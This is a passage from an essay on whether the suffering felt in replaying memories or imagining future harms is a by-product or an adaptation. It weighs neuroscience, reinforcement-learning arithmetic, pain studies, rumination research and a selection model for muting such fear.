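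As evidence, the chapter cites research that found the same brain areas at work in physical, social and psychological pain. Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues tested this more closely in 2014. They scanned 60 people while they felt painful heat and while they looked at photographs of former partners who had rejected them. They then trained one program to recognise the brain's response to heat and another its response to rejection. Each program did well at its own task and no better than chance at the other, although both experiences had increased activity in some of the same regions. Looking at a photograph of a former partner probably brings back the break-up, so this experiment comes fairly close to felt replay. The results suggest that the pain of rejection doesn't simply travel along the pathway for physical pain, although it may still reach most of the brain by another route.

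Hyvärinen's own account of reward also raises a difficulty. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* describes how certain neurons signal prediction errors through quick changes in dopamine levels. It adds that dopamine probably doesn't produce the feeling of pleasure, which depends mainly on other transmitters, the opioids. If the signal that something was better than expected is not itself the pleasure, the signal that something was worse than expected may not itself be the suffering. Evidence about pleasure can't settle the matter for pain, but it weakens the assumption that an error signal has to hurt.

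### A model in which pain takes over

Blum and Blum (2021), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, describe precisely how a broadcast of pain might work. They build on the psychologist Bernard Baars's comparison of consciousness to a theatre, in which a large audience of unconscious specialists watches a small stage. In their version, the audience is a very large number of processors, and the stage is a short-term memory that holds one item at a time. At each tick of a clock, every processor submits an item with a weight. The weight's size is the processor's estimate of the item's importance, and its sign marks the item as good or bad. The items compete as in a knockout tournament, and the winner is broadcast to all the processors at once. Blum and Blum define conscious awareness as the processors' reception of this broadcast.

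In the version they prefer, an item's chance of winning is proportional to its importance. Suppose four items have importance 1, 3, 2 and 4. The item with importance 3 wins three times in ten. If that item is the thought of the drill, the woman thinks about the drill 30% of the time and can still follow a conversation. If real drilling has an importance of 63 and the other items have a total importance of 7, the drilling wins 90% of the time, and she can think of little else.

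Intense pain keeps other items out of short-term memory, and its negative weight makes every processor spend part of its time trying to reduce it. Above a fixed intensity, the broadcast also becomes an interrupt, which forces processors to put their work aside and attend to its cause, whereas they may disregard an ordinary broadcast. Blum and Blum compare this to the moment when a ligament tears. Milder and chronic pains don't stop all other work, but they make it harder for other items to enter short-term memory.

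A later paper on the same model, *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024), distinguishes knowing about a pain from suffering from it. When the system becomes aware of a strongly negative item, a built-in command makes each processor spend all its free time trying to lower the item's intensity. According to the paper, the system experiences this forced change in its work as painful.

It isn't obvious that a system would feel pain just because an alarm interrupts all its parts. When a fire alarm makes everyone in an office stop working, the office as a whole isn't in pain. Blum and Blum believe their machine would have feelings, but they admit they can't prove it without a definition of what it is to feel conscious.

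Whether or not the machine would feel anything, the model shows that a brain could evaluate an event as bad without setting off a general alarm. Each processor gives its item a negative weight before the competition begins, and most items lose, so the system constantly evaluates things as bad without broadcasting them. Processors can also form direct links that bypass short-term memory, so a replayed event could reach the networks that need to learn from it without disturbing the others. Even if the event won the competition, its intensity could stay below the level that triggers an interrupt.

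Real pain can also lose its unpleasantness. People with pain asymbolia know where a pain is and how strong it is, but don't suffer from it. Blum and Blum describe one form in which people typically giggle when someone pinches or pricks them, and another in which they grimace and cry out but don't suffer. These cases show that people can be aware of pain without suffering, but not clearly that a brain can evaluate pain as bad without suffering, because someone who giggles at a pinprick may no longer count it as bad.

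### Marking an event as bad without an alarm

A program that uses experience replay runs the same calculation on real and replayed events. It can read a reward of −10, whether new or stored, and adjust its estimate without interrupting anything else. This shows that using the same input doesn't force a system to produce all the same outputs, though it doesn't refute Hyvärinen, whose claim is about brains.

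His argument is more convincing for a system that already has an alarm. Suppose an engineer builds a cleaning robot with an alarm that stops all its jobs whenever it evaluates an event below −8. The robot falls down some stairs, which it evaluates at −10, and later replays the fall while charging its battery. The alarm goes off again because the replay produces the same evaluation. To prevent this, the engineer can add a marker to each event showing whether it is happening now, and make the alarm ignore replayed events. The robot will still learn as much about the stairs as before.

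Without the extra marker, the robot's design would produce false alarms. This supports Hyvärinen's account of how suffering during replay could have begun. But the engineer could stop the false alarms with a small change, so the account doesn't by itself explain why the suffering persists. A comparable change in the brain might be much harder to evolve, but that would have to be shown separately.

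The human brain already has much of the information that such a marker would carry. The woman knows that she is on her sofa and that nobody is drilling. Blum and Blum propose that imagined scenes go to the same places as real ones, but note that people must be able to tell the two apart while awake to avoid hallucinating. Hyvärinen writes that some part of the brain doesn't understand the difference between imagining an event and living through it. If so, the brain has the information that the drill is imaginary, but that information either doesn't reach the circuits that produce the fear or is too weak to stop them.

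Hyvärinen's summary of his theory also allows for replay that doesn't hurt. In *Overview of the causes and mechanisms*, his flowchart puts replaying events and treating replayed events as real in separate boxes, both optional in an intelligent system. He writes that simulated errors might not lead to suffering in a system that didn't process them almost as if they were real. The link between bad evaluations and the alarm would then depend on how human brains happen to work, and it might vary between people or species.

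The last step of Hyvärinen's argument, that selection does not act against suffering as such, is correct, but it doesn't explain why selection didn't eliminate the lost sleep and attention. He himself points out that someone who can think of nothing but her pain or fear won't find a way out of the situation.

### The frustration equation

Hyvärinen also proposes an informal equation for how much replay adds to suffering. It starts from reward loss, the expected reward minus the reward obtained, which counts as zero when the outcome is as good as expected or better. In *Overview of the causes and mechanisms*, he multiplies this by three other factors:

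frustration = perceived reward loss × certainty × attention × (number of simulations + 1)

Certainty is how sure the person is of the loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attention includes how seriously she takes what she is imagining. The extra 1 stands for the original event.

Suppose a man expects a party to be worth 2, but he embarrasses himself and it turns out to be worth −8, a reward loss of 10. If he is certain of the loss and gives it half his attention, his frustration at the party is 5. If he then replays the evening four times in the same way, the total rises to 25. If he is unsure whether anyone noticed, and his certainty is 0.4 each time, the total is only 10.

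Because the factors multiply, reducing any one of them to zero removes the frustration. *Overview of the causes and mechanisms* uses the equation mainly to identify ways of reducing suffering, such as expecting less or replaying less. Hyvärinen doesn't claim that it can measure how strongly a person suffers. The equation also covers dread indirectly, because he defines a threat as the prediction of a large and sufficiently probable frustration.

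### Why each replay should hurt less

Hyvärinen writes that one replay "almost" doubles the suffering, but the equation weights every replay equally. His definitions suggest a difficulty, though he does not claim this himself. If suffering depends on prediction error, and replay teaches the brain what to expect, each replay should hurt less than the one before.

At C, the real event produces an error of 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update halves the error, so the replays produce errors of 5, 2.5 and so on. However often the animal replays the event, the errors add up to no more than 20, with 10 from the real event and at most 10 from the replays.

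A slower learner's errors shrink more slowly, so their total is larger. With a learning rate of 0.1, the errors are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, and their total approaches 100, of which 90 comes from replay. Each error moves the estimate by the error times the learning rate, and the estimate has to move by 10 altogether, so the errors must add up to 10 divided by the learning rate.

| Size of the error at C | Learning rate 0.5 | Learning rate 0.1 |
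|---|---|---|
| Real event | 10 | 10 |
| First replay | 5 | 9 |
| Fifth replay | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| Twentieth replay | less than 0.001 | 1.2 |
| Total, however many replays | 20 | 100 |
| Part of the total from replay | 10 | 90 |

Replay also produces errors at A and B as the warning spreads back along the path. The value of B eventually falls to −9 and that of A to −8.1, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the errors add up to 90 at B and 81 at A. None of these errors occurred on the real walk, because nothing surprising happened at either place. The errors for the whole path total 271, of which 261 comes from replay.

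These figures partly support Hyvärinen, who argues that the vast majority of suffering may come from remembering and anticipating unpleasant events. A slow learner could suffer far more from replaying an event than from the event itself. A learning rate of 0.1 also fits his remark about doubling, since one replay raises the total at C from 10 to 19. But each further replay adds less. After 22 replays with full certainty and attention, the shrinking errors add up to about 91, compared with 230 if every replay counted as much as the event.

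### What persistent rumination implies

Many embarrassing memories become less painful, but some still hurt after years. If suffering depends on prediction error, persistent rumination is puzzling because the memory keeps both returning and hurting when there is nothing left to learn from it.

Something may renew the error between replays. Suppose the animal makes a harmless visit to C after each replay. With a learning rate of 0.5, each harmless visit moves the estimate halfway back to 0, and each replay moves it halfway to −10. The estimate ends up swinging between about −3.3 and −6.7, so every replay keeps producing an error of about 6.7. A man who goes to an uneventful party every week and replays the humiliating one in between could be in this position. But then each uneventful party should be a pleasant surprise of the same size. Researchers could test this by asking people who ruminate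 whether they feel such relief. Forgetting could also renew the error without producing these pleasant surprises.

Another possibility is that people compare the event with a better version they imagine, rather than with what they have learned to expect. They often replay an event while imagining that they had acted differently. If a woman compares what happened with the better evening she has just imagined, the loss is as large the hundredth time as the first. This explanation fits regret well, but it changes the meaning of reward loss, because she never expected the better evening.

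The strength of the feeling may depend on more than the error. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) presents a model in which the same unexpected loss feels worse when the body's reserves are low. By analogy, an exhausted person might feel a small remaining error strongly. This could slow the decline in suffering but not prevent it, because an error near zero produces little feeling even when amplified.

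In the same model, the bad feeling moves from a loss to a cue that predicts it. This suggests a better explanation of why old memories go on hurting. Hyvärinen notes in *Frustration due to reward prediction error* that bad news produces an error before anything bad has happened. His example is a robot that finds a locked door between it and a dusty room. An unwanted thought could work the same way. Suppose the animal has finished learning about C, so that C is worth −10 and the outcome there is no longer a surprise. It is resting in its nest, expecting nothing bad, when the thought of C comes up. If its brain treats the thought as arriving at C, the value of its situation drops. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 9, and it will be about as large the next time if the animal can't predict when the thought will come.

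This would explain why familiar memories can still hurt, but only if the brain treats a thought as a change in its situation. The woman already knew about her appointment when it came into her mind, so she learned nothing new from the thought. On this account, rumination persists because the brain fails to use its knowledge that thinking of an event differs from being in it. The by-product explanation depends on that failure. If such thoughts came often enough, the brain would begin to expect them at ordinary moments. Each thought would then be less of a surprise, but the ordinary moments would have a lower value.

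Alternatively, suffering may depend on how bad an event is, whether or not it is a surprise. Physical pain seems to work partly this way, since a tenth injection still hurts even when the patient fully expects it. *Defining suffering* excludes physical pain from its definition, but if replay uses the pain system, it could share this property. Hyvärinen rejects the idea that a low state value is enough for frustration, because it isn't obvious what level should count as low. Comparing outcomes with expectations solves that problem, but it implies that a fully expected loss causes no frustration.

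Researchers could try to separate these explanations by comparing how much a memory hurts when people recall it at a fixed time with how much it hurts when it intrudes without warning. The intrusion should hurt more if suffering depends on surprise, and about the same if it depends on how bad the event was. But people also have more control over a memory they recall deliberately, so the experiment would need to vary predictability without changing control. Researchers could do this by showing everyone the same reminders and warning only half the participants before each one appears.

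## Arguments that the feeling does useful work

If the by-product explanation is right, the woman's fear on the sofa does nothing for her. Several researchers think instead that such feelings help people and animals act better. Some of their proposals concern injuries that are happening, and others events that a person only remembers or imagines. A good explanation of why a burn hurts may not explain why the thought of a burn hurts.

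### A warning that is hard to ignore

Richard Dawkins asked in *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009) why pain has to be so painful. In theory, an animal's brain could raise the equivalent of a red flag whenever the animal damaged itself, and the animal could learn to avoid the cause without suffering. Dawkins had no firm answer, but he suggested that an animal might ignore the flag if a competing urge were strong enough.

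This answer assumes that animals often benefit immediately from ignoring an injury, that they are bad at judging when the benefit is worth it, and that unpleasantness affects decisions in a way that information alone doesn't. A failed medical device provides some evidence for these assumptions.

The surgeon Paul Brand treated people with leprosy in India. According to Christianity Today, he concluded that most of the ulcers, blindness and missing fingers and toes in leprosy result from a loss of sensation, because patients injure themselves without noticing. Brand, who wrote about his work in *Pain* (1993), later directed research at a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, where his team tried to build an artificial pain system. The online essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* summarises the attempt. The team made gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and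 warned the wearer of danger, but patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had an immediate benefit. When the team added electric shocks, patients switched them off, did the dangerous thing and switched them on again.

The patients knew what the warnings meant, so ignorance doesn't explain their behaviour. They treated a harmless signal much as Dawkins thought an animal would treat a red flag. But the shocks also failed, even though they were unpleasant. Patients could turn them off for ten minutes to finish a job, which nobody can do with the pain of a burn. This suggests that a warning has to be both unpleasant and outside the control of the person who feels it. The evidence is a surgeon's recollection of his patients, not a controlled experiment, and the equipment may have given so many false alarms that people learned to disregard it.

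People born without normal pain show what can happen without such a warning. Brand described a girl called Tanya, who bit off the tip of her finger as a toddler and painted with the blood. By the age of 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall described a woman, Miss C., who didn't turn over in her sleep or shift her weight when she stood. Her knees, hips and spine deteriorated. Members of the Marsili family in Italy feel pain only briefly, and they too accumulate broken bones and scars. Their case suggests that pain is also useful after an injury, presumably because it makes people rest the damaged part.

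Miss C. lacked both the unpleasantness of pain and information about her joints, so her case can't show which of the two she needed. Tanya's case is more helpful because she felt a tingling when she burned or bit herself. The tingling could have warned her, but she rather enjoyed it.

The case of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with mutations that greatly reduce her pain, may also tell us something about worry. The biologist Matthew Hill associates a common mutation in one of the same genes with low anxiety and forgetfulness. Cameron often burns or cuts herself doing housework, she almost waited too long to have a damaged hip and hand treated, and she took in foster children who stole her savings. A more anxious person might have gone to the doctor earlier, but Cameron also had little reason to go because her joints didn't hurt. Since she has several unusual traits, her case alone can't show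 what her lack of anxiety did by itself.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* also offers a theory of why a painful warning works. Natural selection tests habits reliably but slowly, by eliminating animals with bad ones. A brain plans much faster, but its plans may rest on mistakes. Pain keeps those plans in check because it gives the brain constant information about the body that no plan can cancel. The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella imagined a creature whose feelings always agree with its plans, so that running across hot sand to reach water feels good. But according to the essay, if the plan were mistaken, for example because there was no water, the creature would run happily until it was crippled.

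This theory fits injury because the pain comes from the body and can reveal a mistake in the plan. Imagined pain comes from the same beliefs as the plan. If the woman wrongly believes that her dentist doesn't use anaesthetic, she will imagine drilling without it, and her fear won't correct the mistake. The brain already received the new information from a remembered injury when the injury happened. Replay can still spread the bad value to earlier places on the path, as in the example with A, B and C, but that doesn't require an inescapable alarm. Injury is also more urgent. A hand on a stove burns more deeply every second, whereas the woman loses nothing by ignoring the thought of Tuesday until after dinner.

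On the other hand, a thought is even easier to dismiss than a red flag. A man who finds a lump under his skin can ignore it for months if the idea of cancer doesn't frighten him. He may need some fear to see a doctor, though this justifies the fear only until he has made the appointment.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had a different idea of how pain compels attention. In a draft chapter, *From Pain to Suffering*, he argued that pain can make people remove its cause only by disrupting most of their other goals (Minsky, 2005). His example is Joan, whose knee begins to hurt when she has a report to finish. She goes back to work if she can relieve the pain, but otherwise it disrupts more and more of her thinking. Minsky thought suffering was this spreading disruption. He suggested that humiliation might disrupt thinking through the same mechanisms as a deep ache,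 though he admitted that nobody could yet demonstrate the process in a brain.

In Minsky's account, the disruption is useful, and prolonged suffering is a failure of that mechanism. When Joan's knee hurts, she can take a pill or rest her leg. The woman on the sofa can't remove a drill that won't touch her until Tuesday, so the mechanism has nothing to act on. Applied to felt replay, his account is therefore closer to the by-product explanation than to an adaptive one.

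### Feeling as a preview

In a 2007 paper on prospection, or imagining the future, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson proposed that people predict whether they will like an event by imagining it and noticing how they feel. In their account, the feeling arises because the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, simulates the experience, and evolutionarily older structures beneath it react partly as if the experience were real.

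Hyvärinen attributes needless suffering to the failure of some part of the brain to distinguish imagination from reality. Gilbert and Wilson think the same failure makes imagination informative. If the older brain structures reacted only to a real drill, the woman would learn nothing from them beforehand about how she would feel in the chair.

Schulz and Robins (2022) make an evolutionary case for this kind of preview in *Episodic Memory, Simulated Future Planning, and their Evolution*. They accept that many decisions don't require it. Someone who knows there is a 25% chance of rain and that her clothes are dry-clean only can decide to take an umbrella without imagining herself wet. But social decisions often depend on details that are hard to put into rules. Whether a man should join a hunting party may depend on who else is going, how well they get on and what the rest of the group will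 think. Emotions already respond to such details in real life, and Schulz and Robins argue that these responses correlate with reproductive success well enough to be a useful guide. A man who imagines the hunt could therefore use his emotional reaction to evaluate it quickly.

This argument shows how the ability could have been useful, but it doesn't show that people who feel more during simulations choose better. Antonio Damasio's work comes closer to testing this. He proposed that bodily reactions such as sweating or a tightening stomach, which he called somatic markers, become associated with options that previously turned out well or badly. When a person considers an option again, the reaction returns and influences the choice.

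Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested this with the Iowa gambling task, in which players repeatedly take cards from four decks. In the two bad decks, each card wins $100, but occasional losses total $1,250 over ten cards, for a net loss of $250. In the two good decks, each card wins only $50, but the losses total just $250 over ten cards, for a net gain of $250. In a 1997 paper, the researchers reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck and began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, didn't sweat in advance and kept choosing badly, although some of them could say which decks were bad.

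Tiago Maia and James McClelland re-examined this evidence in 2004. The earlier study had asked players broad questions about what they knew. Maia and McClelland asked much more specific ones, such as how good or bad each deck was, and found that players who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choices. The players could therefore have been acting on this knowledge, without using bodily signals.

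Two other findings further weaken the evidence from this task. In 2002 Ingrid Tomb and colleagues changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing the good decks, but still chose them. The sweating seems to have reflected the size of the possible wins and losses rather than a warning. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of wins. Patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy people. In the original task, they may have had trouble changing their minds about a deck that started well, rather than trouble sensing danger.

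Even if Damasio is right about the task, sweating shows that the player was aroused, not that an unpleasant feeling guided the choice. People who form no mental images also make decisions, so the preview can't be the only way to decide.

Gilbert and Wilson themselves stressed that previews are often wrong. People tend to build them from unusual memories, and they leave out ordinary details. In one experiment by Gilbert, Wilson and Carey Morewedge, train passengers recalled a time they had missed a train. Some could choose any occasion, while others had to recall their worst. The two groups described experiences that were about equally bad, and those with a free choice expected to feel correspondingly bad if they missed a train that day. If the woman thinks of her most painful visit to the dentist whenever she imagines the next one, her fear is a poor forecast. Even a poor forecast could have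 been better than none, but repeating a biased one doesn't make it more accurate.

The larger difficulty is how long the feeling lasts. Once the woman has felt how bad the drilling is likely to be, she has the information she needs, and the preview account doesn't explain why she would go on feeling it for the rest of the evening.

The account may not cover painful memories. Schulz and Robins think that episodic memory, the ability to relive past experiences, is itself a by-product of simulating the future. A brain that plans has to store some of its simulations until it can act on them, and mark them as different from what is happening now. Once it can do this, it can store past experiences in the same form. But people don't have to choose between pasts, so emotional reactions to them can't guide a choice. Dread of the dentist would then be part of an adaptation, and the pain of remembering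 an old humiliation would be a by-product of it.

An animal that relives a bad walk can choose a better path the next day, so a memory can affect future decisions. In reply to a similar argument, Schulz and Robins argue that an animal could learn just as well from a detailed record of the facts, without reliving the experience. If they are right, the usefulness of learning from the past doesn't explain why remembering it hurts.

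### Feeling as a brake on impatience

People often act against their own long-term interests because distant outcomes matter less to them than immediate ones. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer suggested in 2008 that mental time travel, which means reliving the past and imagining the future, helps correct this. Vividly imagining a consequence produces an emotion now, and that emotion can compete with an immediate temptation, whereas just knowing about the consequence often can't.

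Psychologists call the loss of weight with time delay discounting, and they often describe it with this formula:

present weight = size of outcome ÷ (1 + k × delay)

A larger k means a more impatient person. Suppose k is 0.2, with delay measured in weeks. The drilling has a size of 50, and leaving the tooth alone would lead to a toothache of size 100 ten weeks after the appointment. The toothache has the greater weight when the woman books the appointment twenty weeks ahead, but the drilling has the greater weight on the day.

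| | Weight of the drilling | Weight of the toothache | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty weeks before | 10 | 14.3 | Books the appointment |
| On the day | 50 | 33.3 | Cancels it |
| On the day, with k lowered to 0.08 | 50 | 55.6 | Goes |

The tooth and the drill are the same in all three rows. She changes her mind because nearby outcomes gain weight faster than distant ones as the day approaches. If imagining the toothache lowered her k to 0.08, she would keep the appointment.

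Some experiments support this part of Boyer's idea. Jan Peters and Christian Büchel (2010) asked volunteers to choose between money now and more money later. Some trials included a reminder of something the volunteer had planned for around the later date, such as a holiday. Volunteers chose to wait for the larger amount more often on these trials, and the effect was greater in those who reported more vivid images.

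But a holiday is pleasant, and the suffering in felt replay comes from thinking about unpleasant things. Studies of unpleasant imagery have found conflicting results. Lingqi Liu and colleagues reported in 2013 that imagining negative events made people more impatient. Adam Bulley and colleagues found in 2019 that imagining either positive or negative events made people more patient. The second result fits Boyer's argument better, but if both kinds of imagery increase patience, the hurt may not produce the effect. Thinking about the future in detail may be enough.

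Schulz and Robins raise three objections to Boyer. First, discounting the future is often sensible because the future is uncertain, so memory would have to correct only the discounting that makes people change their minds. Second, memory would have to adjust the vividness of each event to how long ago it happened, and they see no sign that it does. The third and most persuasive objection comes from KC, a patient who lost his ability to relive the past after a motorcycle accident. Boyer and other researchers reported in 2012 that KC still discounted the future in the same ways as other people.

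KC's case shows that ordinary patience doesn't depend on reliving one's own past, but vivid imagination could still make a person more patient than usual. Two studies from 2015 examined this in other people with amnesia. Donna Kwan and colleagues found that reminders of personal future events could reduce discounting even in people who had great difficulty imagining such events, but Daniela Palombo and colleagues found no such benefit in their patients.

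The woman also dreads the drill rather than the toothache, and this gives her a reason to cancel her appointment. In a 2006 study, Gregory Berns and colleagues had volunteers wait for electric shocks to the foot, then offered them choices between shocks of different strengths after different delays. Some volunteers disliked waiting so much that they chose a stronger shock soon over a weaker one later, so their dread led them to accept more pain.

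### A common currency for choices

An animal that pulls its foot off a thorn by reflex protects the foot whether or not it feels anything. Farnsworth and Elwood (2023) therefore argue in *Why it hurts* that pain is useful only to animals that can choose freely between actions, meaning that they predict the result of each action and pick the best instead of following a fixed rule such as "in state S, do X". These animals need a common scale, like utility in economics, to compare results as different as a meal, a mate and an injured leg.

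In Farnsworth and Elwood's model, an animal predicts the outcome of each possible action, and its brain rates each prediction on a scale from bad to good. A hormone could carry this rating through the body. The rating then makes the action easier or harder to start. Pain gives the injury a high priority but leaves the animal free to do something more important, such as fleeing from a predator despite a broken leg.

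Earlier experiments on hermit crabs show the sort of behaviour they have in mind. Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported in 2009 that crabs were more likely to abandon their shells after a small electric shock if the shells were of a kind that crabs like less. In 2016 Barry Magee and Elwood found that shocked crabs were less likely to leave when they could smell a predator. The crabs seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell and the danger outside. A reflex that took no account of either would not produce this pattern, though a more complicated set of fixed rules might.

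Farnsworth and Elwood accept this last point in principle, granting that an animal could even anticipate the future by following fixed rules and that such an animal would not need pain. They think pain becomes necessary when the whole animal evaluates its options and no built-in rule determines the result. They argue that fixed rules can't replace this evaluation, partly because it involves an indeterminate number of states. But their own estimates of that number are finite, though large. A network of 70 artificial neurons, each either on or off, has about 10²¹ possible states, and they calculate that 1% of a fruit fly's neurons could have 10³⁰⁰. A device with 10³⁰⁰ states is far too complicated for anyone to describe in full, but it can still follow rules, and choosing the action with the highest value is itself a rule.

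Farnsworth and Elwood describe pain as awareness of the gap between the animal's current state and the comfortable state it seeks. Although the animal in their account compares predictions, the account doesn't directly explain why imagined harms hurt. The woman on the sofa is already comfortable, so to explain her fear they would have to add that her brain treats the imagined state as her current one. The by-product explanation relies on the same confusion.

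A related argument is that feelings explain why a reasoning animal does anything at all. Suppose an early human asks why she should go hunting. She needs food, and she will die without it, but she can still ask why that matters. Each answer raises another question, and something has to stop this motivational regress. Evolution could not easily have given her the single goal of leaving many descendants, because her ancestors already had separate drives such as hunger and fear, and no brain can measure its own reproductive success from moment to moment. According to this argument, feelings stop the regress. Pain seems bad to her in itself, so she doesn't need a further reason to avoid it.

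People with akinetic mutism, a condition that can follow damage to the middle of the frontal lobes, seem to show what happens when nothing matters to a person. They are awake but hardly speak or move. Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a patient who said after recovering that she had been able to follow conversations but had felt no will to reply. Her illness affected her drive to act as well as her feelings, so her case can't show that her drive had depended on her feelings.

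The regress argument establishes that a planner needs some values it doesn't question, but those values need not be feelings. The learner in the example with A, B and C ranks −10 below 0 without any further justification, so no regress arises.

### Rumination as problem-solving

In 2009, Paul Andrews and J. Anderson Thomson made the boldest claim for the usefulness of felt replay. They proposed that depression is an adaptation for analysing complex problems, especially social ones. A woman whose marriage is failing, for example, may need weeks of concentrated thought to decide what to do. On their account, depression makes this possible by reducing her interest in food, sex and company, so that fewer things distract her, and by bringing the painful problem back to mind until she solves it.

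Andrews and Thomson had some evidence for their view. Depression often begins with a serious social problem, and in some experiments mildly sad people examined evidence more carefully than happy people did. Many people who ruminate also believe that ruminating gives them insight.

Researchers who have tested whether rumination improves solutions have mostly found that it makes them worse. Sonja Lyubomirsky and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema (1995) had students with low mood spend eight minutes thinking either about their feelings or about neutral subjects. The students then suggested ways of dealing with imaginary problems, such as a friend who was avoiding them. Those who had thought about their feelings offered worse solutions than those who had thought about neutral subjects, who did about as well as students whose mood was normal. Catherine Donaldson and Dominic Lam (2004) found a similar difference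 in patients with major depression.

Andrews and Thomson could say that these experiments don't test their claim, because they involved eight minutes and an imaginary friend rather than several weeks and a real marriage. Longer studies don't help them much, however. Nolen-Hoeksema and Jannay Morrow had happened to question a group of students shortly before the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco. Those who already tended to ruminate were more depressed both ten days and seven weeks after it, even allowing for how depressed they had been before. The ruminators may have been solving harder problems, but nobody has shown that they were.

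In 2005 Edward Watkins and Michelle Moulds asked depressed patients to think about themselves either abstractly (for example, why they felt as they did) or concretely (for example, what they were experiencing from moment to moment). Concrete thinking improved their solutions to social problems compared with abstract thinking. Since depressive rumination tends to be abstract, it seems poorly suited to the problem-solving that Andrews and Thomson attribute to it.

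Bereavement is also hard for the theory to explain, because a widower may ruminate for months over a death from old age that he could not have prevented. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* discusses a 2021 version of the theory by Steven Hollon and colleagues, in which depression makes people search the past for mistakes. It replies that the widower may be wrong to think he made no mistake. Since something terrible did happen, a long search could be worthwhile even if the chance of finding one is small.

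A simple calculation shows the limits of this reply. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he made a mistake he could learn from, and each careful review would reveal such a mistake half the time. The first review has a 10% chance of finding something. Each review that finds nothing makes a mistake less likely, so the chance falls to 5.6% for the second review, 2.9% for the third and 1.5% for the fourth. A few reviews may be worthwhile because the stakes are so high, but unless he learns something new, the reasons for continuing weaken too quickly to support going over the same death hundreds of times.

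The pain could also defeat its supposed purpose. It may keep the woman's attention on her marriage, but it also gives her a reason to watch television, drink or do anything else that stops her thinking about it. Andrews and Thomson's explanation works only if the pain produces more analysis than avoidance, and the experiments so far don't show that it does.

### How directly each account explains felt replay

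The preview account is the most direct argument that the feeling is useful. In this account, the unpleasant feeling about an imagined event is itself the information a person uses, so a brain without the feeling would lack that information. The account explains brief dread before a decision better than prolonged dread after it, and it may not explain painful memories. Antti Revonsuo's theory that dreams let people practise responding to threats is also quite direct, though it concerns sleep.

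Boyer's account ranks second. It too gives the feeling a use when the event is absent, but only when the person imagines a consequence she would otherwise neglect. Andrews and Thomson's proposal addresses the long, repetitive thinking that the preview account leaves out. It ranks third because it has the most evidence against it, and because the low mood in their theory mainly keeps a person thinking. A brain might hold her attention on a problem without making each thought hurt.

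The common-currency and regress arguments explain why an imagined harm has to count as bad, but they need an extra step to explain why it hurts. The warning account ranks last, although it has the most striking evidence. Brand's patients and Tanya show how badly people can fare when an injury doesn't hurt, but their cases don't show whether it helps to fear a harm that is still days away.

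## When selection would and would not favour an off switch

Natural selection acts against lost sleep and missed meals but not, as Hyvärinen points out, against suffering itself. If the woman's fear on the sofa has effects like these and does little to help her, a mutation that muted such fear might have spread among her ancestors, depending on what else the mutation did.

### The condition

Suppose a mutation builds a switch that mutes fear during replay. Its net advantage, s, is the proportion by which carriers leave more offspring than everyone else:

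s = saving − building cost − lost learning and motivation − (misfire chance × harm)

The saving comes from better sleep, more attention to the surroundings and less time with a racing heart. Building the switch requires extra nerve tissue and the energy to run it. Lost learning and motivation means whatever the feeling would have contributed, such as prompting a call to the dentist that a calmer woman would not make. A misfire happens when the switch mutes the fear of a real danger as if the danger were imagined. The misfire chance is the chance of this over a carrier's lifetime, and the harm is the share of her offspring she loses as a result.

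The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody knows the real values. Suppose the saving is 0.001, or one extra offspring in a thousand, and building the switch subtracts 0.0002. Carriers lose no learning or motivation, but one in a thousand has a misfire and loses half her offspring. Then s is 0.001 − 0.0002 − 0.0005, or +0.0003, and selection favours the switch. If misfires are twice as common, s is −0.0002 and selection removes the switch, although it would spare its carriers just as much suffering.

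| Invented case | Saving | Building cost | Lost learning and motivation | Misfire chance × harm | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full switch | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.001 × 0.5 | +0.0003 |
| Misfires twice as often | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.002 × 0.5 | −0.0002 |
| Carriers prepare slightly less for danger | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.001 × 0.5 | −0.0001 |
| Only halves the fear, misfires twice as often | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.002 × 0.1 | +0.0001 |

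With these values, the full switch breaks even at a misfire chance of 0.0016. If an animal meets 500 real dangers in its life and muting any one of them would halve its number of offspring, the switch can misfire in only about three of every million dangers.

Selection can favour a partial switch even when it would not favour a full one, because an animal that feels half its usual fear of a real predator will probably still run. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse makes a similar assumption about defences that vary in strength. He writes that even a little pain effectively stops an animal from doing whatever is damaging its tissues, and that pain twice as disabling probably doesn't protect it twice as well.

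The condition also creates a problem for the by-product explanation. Suppose the conscious feeling has no effects of its own, and arousal alone keeps the woman awake. A switch that removed only the feeling would give her no advantage, and selection would oppose it because building it would still use resources. To spread, a switch has to mute something that affects behaviour or health, such as arousal or the way a fearful thought captures attention. If the feeling drives those effects, muting it could help, but muting it in front of a real predator could be fatal.

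### Small advantages and chance

Chance also affects who leaves descendants. A carrier of a helpful mutation may drown young, and each of her children has only an even chance of inheriting it. Biologists call the combined effect of such accidents genetic drift. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* gives the general rule that selection can't eliminate a harmful variant unless its disadvantage exceeds the power of drift. The same limit applies to helpful variants.

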